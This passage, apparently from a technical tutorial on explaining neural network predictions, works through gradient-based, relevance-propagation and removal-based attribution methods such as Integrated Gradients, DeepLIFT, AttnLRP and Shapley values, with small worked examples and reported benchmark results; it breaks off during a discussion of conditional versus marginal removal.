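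The decomposition is exact, but it assigns the −2 to the threshold itself, so it doesn't determine which input the threshold of 1 should count against. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that one score per input can't meet both of their requirements. Within a region where the network follows a single linear formula, the scores should depend only on that formula, and the scores and the input together should determine the output. A linear formula with D inputs has D + 1 coefficients, including the constant, so D scores are too few to represent it.

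The extra shares are harder to interpret because a large network has many biases. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single map, called FullGrad. They take the absolute value of each layer's bias shares, rescale them, stretch them to the size of the image and add them to the gradient-times-input map. After these steps, the values no longer add up exactly to the output, as they do in the decomposition FullGrad is based on.

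### Flat regions and distant changes

An input can have a large effect overall and a derivative of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the derivative and gradient times input are both 0, even though x is the only input and f(2) − f(0) = 1. This is called saturation. The full-gradient decomposition attributes the whole output of 1 to the constant at the front of the formula and nothing to x. That correctly describes the formula near x = 2, but it does little to explain why the output is 1 and not 0.

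Saturation is a particular problem when the output is a probability. The S-shaped function that often produces probabilities has slope p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. All the derivatives therefore shrink as the prediction becomes more certain. Differentiating the score before it is converted to a probability avoids this flattening, but hidden units can still saturate. One remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, and so includes the steep part of the curve.

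A derivative describes only small changes, and saturation is an extreme case of this limit. In a ReLU network, the derivative predicts the output exactly until some hidden unit switches on or off. In the example network at (2, 1), the derivative of 1 for x1 correctly predicts that lowering x1 by 1 will lower the output from 3 to 2. But at that point the second hidden unit switches off and the slope becomes 2, so lowering x1 to 0 brings the output to 0 instead of the predicted 1. When a refused loan applicant asks what would happen with an income a third higher, the derivative's prediction may be accurate or badly wrong, and the applicant can't tell which from the derivative alone.

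### Noisy derivatives and SmoothGrad

In deep networks, derivatives can change considerably between inputs that look the same to people. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, added random noise too faint for a person to notice, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the line between the original and the noisy version. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. A small ripple in the output is enough to cause this. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10.

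*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) explains why depth makes derivatives irregular. A derivative is the sum of the contributions from every path through the network whose units are all on. If half the units in each layer are on for one input, and half of those are also on for a second input, the share of paths common to both inputs halves with every layer. The correlation between their derivatives is then 1/2^L after L layers, or about one in 17 million after 24. It falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With suitable scaling, the predicted correlation in such a network is still 0.7 after 100 layers. The analysis applies to networks with random weights, before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training.

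A speckled saliency map may accurately show an irregular function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* by changing the network instead of the explanation. They trained image classifiers with the same settings, except that some used the ReLU and others used a version of it with a rounded corner. In one comparison, rounding the corner reduced their measure of fine detail in the plain gradient maps by 48%. At least part of the speckle therefore comes from sharp corners in the network's function, not from a fault in how people compute or draw the map.

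SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Here ∇f is the gradient and each ε_k is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since they had no correct answers to compare them with. In a random sample of 200 images, the highlighted regions were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient.

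SmoothGrad takes more computation, since 50 copies need 50 forward and backward passes, but its more important drawback is that the result no longer describes the original network. Averaging the gradients is the same as taking the gradient of an averaged function, so SmoothGrad gives the derivatives of a blurred function whose value at each point is the mean of f over the noise. For the example network at (2, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives derivatives of about 1.08 and 2.60 instead of 1 and 3, because the noise sometimes switches a hidden unit off. Blurring can help a little with saturation, but only if the noise reaches the steep part of the curve. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the derivative from 0 to 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, the derivative is only 0.006.

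Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the difference between the gradients of the original and blurred functions, and estimate it from the change in fine detail. SmoothGrad removed 27% of the detail for their small ReLU classifier, 6% for a widely used 50-layer network and less than 1% for a vision transformer, so its effect depends heavily on the architecture. The estimate is rough because two maps can have equally fine detail and still highlight different pixels.

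The noisy copies may also be off-distribution inputs. Noise can push an almost white pixel past the largest value a real image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to the map, and reports that they make up as much as 12.62% of the samples. It proposes adapting the sampling to reduce them.

### Derivatives in language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. But the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that can change gradually. Researchers therefore differentiate the model's output with respect to the embeddings. This gives a derivative for every number in every embedding, and they then have to combine each token's derivatives into one score.

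Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use gradient times input in *ABLE*. They give a model a multiple-choice question, differentiate the log-probability of one answer with respect to the embedding of each token in the question, multiply each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding, and add up the products for each token. The implied baseline is an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They did this for 239 models and 1,200 questions. Comparing the models' resulting patterns predicted with 87% accuracy whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a retrained version of the other. The patterns evidently carry information about the models, but this doesn't establish that the highest-scoring words produced the answers.

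Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from a different quantity. Before a language model chooses the next token, it computes a final hidden state y, a list of numbers that determines the scores of all the possible tokens. The derivatives of every number in y with respect to every number in the embedding of token t form a table called the Jacobian, J_t. Computing the whole table would need one backward pass for each number in y. Instead, Liu and colleagues choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and compute how far a small change to the token could move y in that direction:

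Influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. One backward pass from the single number v·y gives the influence of every token. The choice of v determines which aspect of the prediction the scores concern:

- Semantic Scope uses the weights that convert y into the score of one chosen token, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's score.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y most alters the probabilities of all the tokens together.
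- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Moving y in this direction makes it longer or shorter, which makes the prediction more or less certain.

Fisher Scope needs this indirect approach because the distance between the original and changed probabilities is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so the distance's first derivative is zero for every token. The method is useful when several continuations are reasonable, as in translation, because the score of any one word may then summarize the prediction poorly.

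In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". These scores are lengths, so they can't be negative. A high score means that small changes to a word's embedding could change the prediction strongly, not that the word made the prediction more likely.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed the best older method. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients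 performed best in the other.

The margins were often small. On the last-word task, for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the average fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. Most of the benefit came from using derivatives at all, and only a little from the choice of direction. More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope did this well without information about the correct token, while the older methods differentiated that token's score directly.

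The method takes little compute. For one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. But the method relies on a linear approximation around the current embeddings, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as deleting a word. Liu and colleagues also found high influence scores for early tokens even when the model was continuing a random series of numbers, where the early values should hardly matter. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct attention to the first few tokens regardless of their content.

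## How can an output be divided among the inputs so that the shares add up?

At (2, 1), the example network's output is 3, but gradient times input gives x1 a share of 2 and x2 a share of 3, which add up to 5. Shares that do add up have the property of completeness. If x′ is the baseline and a_i is the attribution of input i, then

Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′)

When completeness holds, the size of an attribution is the amount that the input contributed to the change from f(x′) to f(x), and its sign shows whether the input raised or lowered the output (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*). This matters most when people use the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit records, where a customer could read the shares in dollars. They also explained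 a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%, percentages that only make sense if the shares have a known total.

Completeness alone is a weak requirement, because dividing f(x) − f(x′) equally among the inputs would satisfy it whatever the network computes. The methods in this section differ in what else they require. A later section covers a theorem about the limits of complete methods.

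### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages each derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the input's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The points on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) are (2α, α), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first hidden unit receives 3α − 1, so it turns on at α = 1/3. The second receives α, so it is on along the whole line.

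| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for α between 0 and 1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| Derivative for α between 1/3 and 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average derivative | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| Change in the input | 2 | 1 |
| Share | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The shares add up to 3, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). This works for any network, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A tiny step along the line changes the output by a sum with one term per input, the derivative with respect to that input times that input's step. Integrated Gradients adds up each input's terms along the line to get its share, so the shares add up to the whole change in the output.

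Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With 10 points, the shares in the example are 0.8 and 2.4, which add up to 3.2. With 100 points, they are 0.68 and 2.34, which add up to 3.02. Using one point, the input itself, gives gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off.

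The shares can pass the check even when Integrated Gradients is undefined. A ReLU has no derivative where its argument is exactly zero. Usually the line crosses such a corner at a single point, which doesn't affect the average, but it can also run along the corner. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Integrated Gradients is undefined for the function max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The example network has the same problem on that line, because x1 − x2 is zero throughout. If the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to s, the shares are 1 − s and 1 + s. They add up to the correct total of 2 for any s, even though the division depends on this programming convention.

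### Other paths and the case for a straight line

Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives shares that add up. Suppose we start the example network at (0, 0), raise x1 to 2 and then raise x2 to 1. The output is 0 at the start, 0 after the first change and 3 after the second, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 3. In the opposite order, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 3. (Averaging over all such orders gives the Shapley value, a subject of the next section.)

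Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by listing properties that an attribution method should have besides completeness:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero share.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. This is called implementation invariance.
- An input that the function does not depend on gets a share of zero.
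- If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values at both the input and the baseline, they get equal shares.

They argued that only path methods have the basic properties, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work, some of it their own, found counterexamples to both claims. They prove that the straight line is unique under different assumptions. In one proof, they consider only paths along which no input reverses direction. Among these, only the straight line treats interchangeable inputs equally and gives the same shares when an input's units or zero point change.

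Such proofs are only as persuasive as their assumptions. Consider the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to this point, the output always equals x1, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 the whole output of 1. A method that averages over paths can give each input 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it misleading to credit only one input, since the output would be 0 without the other. The first result is more useful for finding which input limits the output, and the second for finding which inputs the output requires.

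### Is there a neutral baseline?

The choice of baseline can change the shares more than the choice of path. The table shows the Integrated Gradients shares for the example network at (2, 1), where the output is 3 whatever the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
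| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

x2 has the larger share when the baseline is (0, 0) but no share when it is (1, 1), because x2 then has the same value at the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, but the first explains why the output is 3 rather than 0, and the second why it is 3 rather than 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the shares divide the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. The first four baselines in the table all meet this condition, but the share they give x1 ranges from everything to nothing. A zero output is therefore not enough to make a baseline neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal. Otherwise the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions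 would partly reflect the microscope.

For photographs they suggest a black image. They note that random noise also lacks a signal, but black can give cleaner visualizations. For text they use embeddings of all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an all-zero embedding represents a word with no importance.

It is often unclear what counts as no signal. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are features of an image too, and that the average ImageNet photograph, a uniform grey, is not typical either. In a table of applicants, an age of zero is not neutral. Koenen and Wright add that a zero baseline may lie outside the data. The line from the baseline to the input may then pass through inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the network's derivatives. For photographs, one alternative is to start from a heavily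 blurred copy and sharpen it gradually.

Expected Gradients averages the shares over many baselines drawn from the data. The shares then add up to the output minus the average output over those baselines. If the baselines for the example network are (0, 0) and (1, 1), with equal weight, the shares are 5/6 and 7/6, which add up to 3 − 1 = 2. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but someone still has to choose the population from which the baselines are drawn. A refused loan applicant may get a different explanation when compared with all applicants than when compared with only the accepted ones.

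No baseline is neutral for every purpose. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence being explained. Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up the patterns they form, so the shares describe the effect of the patterns.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

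Instead of following a path through the input space, we can start with the output and divide it backwards, one layer at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, calls the quantity being divided relevance. The output's relevance is its own value. Each unit j then divides its relevance R_j among the units or inputs that feed it, in proportion to what each added to its sum z_j:

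R_i←j = (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

The sum z_j includes the bias. The activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

At (2, 1), the first hidden unit's sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the second unit's sum is 2 − 1 = 1. The output is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3, so the first unit has a relevance of 4 and the second has −1.

| | x1 | x2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
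| From the first hidden unit | (2/2)·4 = 4 | (1/2)·4 = 2 | (−1/2)·4 = −2 | 4 |
| From the second hidden unit | (2/1)·(−1) = −2 | (−1/1)·(−1) = 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The total stays at 3 in every layer, a property called conservation, but only if the bias counts as a recipient. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) mention two ways to give all the relevance to the inputs. Dividing the bias's −2 equally between them gives shares of 1 and 2. Leaving the bias out and dividing the first unit's relevance in the ratio 2 to 1 gives shares of 2/3 and 7/3. All three versions conserve relevance, so conservation alone doesn't determine the shares.

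The formula also becomes unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving z_j close to zero. The common ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs a little of the relevance.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input and records how much each unit changes. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference.

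DeepLIFT's rescale rule divides the change in a unit's result by the change in its sum. This ratio, called a multiplier, takes the place of the activation function's slope in the chain rule. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first hidden unit's sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while its result rises by 2, from 0 to 2. Its multiplier is therefore 2/3. The second unit's sum and result both rise by 1, so its multiplier is 1. The shares are:

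- x1: 2 · (1·(2/3)·2 + 1·1·(−1)) = 2/3
- x2: 1 · (1·(2/3)·2 + (−1)·1·(−1)) = 7/3

For min(x1, x2), the rescale rule credits only the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive and negative changes entering a unit and measures the effect of each with and without the other. For the minimum, it gives each input half the output. On the example network, it gives 7/6 and 11/6, because x1 and x2 have opposite effects on the second hidden unit.

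"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, containing inserted patterns that bind two proteins. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, so when both were, each should get a positive share. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, while RevealCancel missed none of the strong ones. But using RevealCancel throughout the network gave more credit to noise than using it only in the last hidden layer and the rescale rule elsewhere.

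### When these methods agree

On the example network, basic relevance propagation matches gradient times input, and DeepLIFT matches Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues explain the first match by rewriting relevance propagation as gradient times input, with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, φ(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods agree in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs.

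The slope and the ratio of output to input differ for other activation functions. At z = 2, where tanh is nearly saturated, its slope is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. The sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is very large for small positive inputs. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments, relevance propagation failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units, apparently because such ratios concentrated the relevance on a few inputs.

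DeepLIFT always matches Integrated Gradients in a network with one hidden layer and a weighted sum as its output. Each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the average slope of its activation function equals the DeepLIFT multiplier. With more layers, the later sums can change at a varying rate as earlier units switch on, and multiplying the average slopes no longer gives the average of their product.

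Sundararajan and colleagues devised two networks that show the difference:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B compute the same function, because they could differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 1.5 and x2 a share of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same shares for network A but 2 and −1 for network B, so it lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues report that relevance propagation also gives different results for the two networks, which is true if the bias gets no share. The basic rule of relevance propagation gives 3, −1 and a bias share of −1 for both networks, because it equals gradient times input here.

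Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple models, and needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT can fail when a network multiplies two computed quantities. Their example is ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). At (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1, but extending the rescale rule to the product in the obvious way gives each input a share of 1. The shares add up to 2, so the method is no longer complete. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25.

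### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, depend on such products. For each token, an attention layer assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and uses them to compute a weighted sum of vectors called values. The weights come from multiplying vectors called queries and keys, then applying the softmax, a function that makes the weights positive and add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a rule has to divide relevance between them.

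*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so it passes all the relevance through the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also omitted the blocks of ordinary hidden units between the attention layers.

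AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, passes relevance through the attention weights as well:

- When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the relevance of the product.
- For the softmax, the method uses a linear approximation at the current input. The constant in this approximation absorbs some of the relevance, because the softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.
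- Relevance passes through the rescaling step of normalisation unchanged. A linear approximation there would assign about 99% of it to a constant.

AttnLRP therefore gives up strict completeness at the softmax. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation, because they assign no relevance to positional encoding, the information about each token's position.

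Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing tokens or image patches with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. They scored each method by the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, so a higher score means a better ranking.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word on Wikipedia | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
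| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

AttnLRP's advantage on the vision transformer comes mostly from the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and reduces noise. When CP-LRP used the same rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, leaving a difference of only 0.13. The language results are better evidence for the new attention rules. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, while removing tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for each.

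### Comparing relevance propagation with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and records how much the output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether relevance propagation can approximate these changes with less computation. The researchers used BERT, a 12-layer language model, in versions trained to classify the sentiment of short texts (the SST dataset) and longer film reviews (IMDB). For each text, they masked one token at a time, measured the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each method's attributions.

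They also ran a removal test like the one above, taking out tokens cumulatively in order of relevance. Higher removal scores in the table are better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
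| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

The older CP-LRP, which ignores the attention weights, agreed much better with leave-one-out on the short texts. On the longer reviews, the two methods did almost equally well, and neither agreed closely with leave-one-out.

You et al. attribute the divergence to two of AttnLRP's rules. One splits a product's share equally between its two factors, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network computes x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If it multiplies x1 and x2 first, x3 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets 12 instead. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

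To test this on a trained network, they built two image classifiers with the same weights. The attention layers had no softmax, so the order of multiplication didn't affect the output. AttnLRP's attributions for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

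The other suspected cause is the softmax rule. A linear approximation at the current input can miss the large change caused by removing a token. To locate the problem, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's layers. On SST, replacing it in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than replacing it in all twelve. Replacing it in the first five layers raised the correlation only to 0.26. They conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results fit this less well, since changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

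CP-LRP omits both the softmax rule and the equal division between weights and values, so either could explain the improvement in this experiment. The effect of multiplication order is well established for the classifiers without a softmax, but the same test can't be run on an ordinary transformer because it has a softmax between the two multiplications.

A method that divides the output can also disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. In the product example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 72, three times the output, so no complete method can reproduce them. In tests by You and colleagues that removed many tokens, both versions of relevance propagation ranked tokens better than leave-one-out. They scored slightly higher on SST and more than twice as high on IMDB, where the test removed tokens in blocks of 16.

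## What does removing an input show?

The results of leave-one-out, which the previous section compared with relevance propagation, can also serve as explanations. Removing an input only requires running the model again, without derivatives or access to the weights, so it works for any kind of model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods rely on this principle. The methods differ in how they remove an input, what they measure afterwards and how they combine the measurements into scores.

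### One input at a time

The simplest way to remove an input from a photograph is to cover part of the image, which is called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position, to test whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most likely label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest activity in the last convolutional layer came from text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most.

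Leave-one-out applies the same idea to any list of inputs. At (2, 1), the example network's output is 3. Setting x1 to 0 gives f(0, 1) = 2·0 − 0 = 0, and setting x2 to 0 gives f(2, 0) = 2·1 − 2 = 0. Removing either input therefore lowers the output by 3, so the two effects add up to 6, twice the original output.

The excess comes from the interaction between the inputs, which we can compute by comparing their joint effect with their separate ones:

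f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3

Neither input produces any output without the other, so the whole output is interaction, and leave-one-out counts it once for each input. For the two smoke detectors in the opening section, the same formula gives an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each detector makes the other redundant, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. With two inputs, the leave-one-out scores always add up to the change from the baseline plus the interaction. This sum is 3 + 3 = 6 in the example network and 1 − 1 = 0 for the detectors.

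The size of the grey square affects which inputs seem important. If either headlight is enough for a network to recognise a car, a square that covers only one headlight at a time will make both seem unimportant.

### Shuffling an input across a dataset

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is a global version of removal. It measures the model's average error on a dataset, shuffles the values of one input among the rows, and measures the error again. The increase is that input's importance. The method needs the correct answers as well as the model, because it measures errors rather than outputs. For a linear regression with squared error, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that the expected increase per row is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the input.

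Interactions inflate these scores too. Suppose the example network's data consist of the four points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and its outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 3 are all correct. Shuffling x1 or x2 alone raises the mean squared error by 2.25 on average. Shuffling both, each in its own random order, raises it by 3.375 on average, which is less than the sum of the two separate increases, 4.5.

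### Shapley values

To divide an interaction instead of counting it twice, we can add the inputs one at a time, starting from the baseline, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For d inputs, the share of input i is

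φ_i = (1/d!) · Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here R runs over the d! possible orders, S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in order R, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The table averages the example network's credits from the two orders in the previous section.

| Order | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | f(2, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0 | f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) = 3 |
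| x2, then x1 | f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 3 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The credits add up to 3 in each order, so their averages do too, which makes Shapley values complete. With two inputs, each gets the effect it has alone plus half the interaction, so the smoke detectors get 1/2 each. Integrated Gradients, with the same baseline, gave 2/3 and 7/3 for the example network. It raises both inputs gradually and together, while the Shapley value is computed only from cases where each input is fully present or fully absent.

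Removing x1 lowers the output by 3, even though its Shapley value is 1.5, so a Shapley value is not a forecast of what removing the input will do.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The paper proves that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the shares are complete, an input that is already missing gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. The theorem is a good reason to use Shapley values once v is fixed, but it doesn't determine what v should be.

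### The cost of exact values and KernelSHAP

An input's credit depends on which inputs are already present, but not on their order. Computing it exactly therefore requires v for every subset of the inputs, and d inputs have 2^d subsets. That means four evaluations for the example network, about a million for 20 inputs and about 10^30 for a 100-word prompt. Decision trees have a structure that allows a faster exact computation, but neural networks in general do not.

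Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets:

1. Write each sampled subset as a list of ones and zeros, where z_i = 1 if input i is present.
2. Compute the network's output for each subset.
3. Fit the linear formula φ_0 + φ_1z_1 + … + φ_dz_d to these outputs by weighted least squares.

A subset with s inputs has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, the weight is 1/4 for subsets of one or three inputs and 1/8 for subsets of two. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the formula to match the network exactly there and makes the shares add up.

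In the example network, this means that φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 3. The output is 0 for both remaining subsets, {x1} and {x2}, so the fit minimizes φ_1² + φ_2², which gives φ_1 = φ_2 = 1.5. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes every subset. With only a sample of the subsets, it gives an estimate, and they report that it needs fewer model evaluations than estimating each input's value separately.

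Another way to save computation is to train a second network to predict the values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this for models that read both pictures and text. It treats groups of tokens as single players and shifts the predicted values by a constant so that they add up to the correct total. Each new explanation then takes little computation, but the shift doesn't guarantee that each group's value is correct.

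### What counts as removed?

The calculations above followed a simple rule, which replaces a removed input with a fixed baseline of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that two other rules are by far the most common in practice. Both average the output over many replacement values:

- Marginal removal draws the replacements from the whole dataset, independently of the inputs that remain: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
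- Conditional removal draws them from cases that share the values of the remaining inputs: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the difference with the rows of a dataset. Suppose we keep x1 = 1 and remove every other input. The conditional version averages the predictions over the rows in which x1 is already 1. The marginal version sets x1 to 1 in every row and then averages the predictions.

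The two rules give the same values when the inputs are independent, but they can disagree about which inputs matter when the inputs are dependent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model that returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. The table shows how each rule explains the output of 1 at (1, 1).

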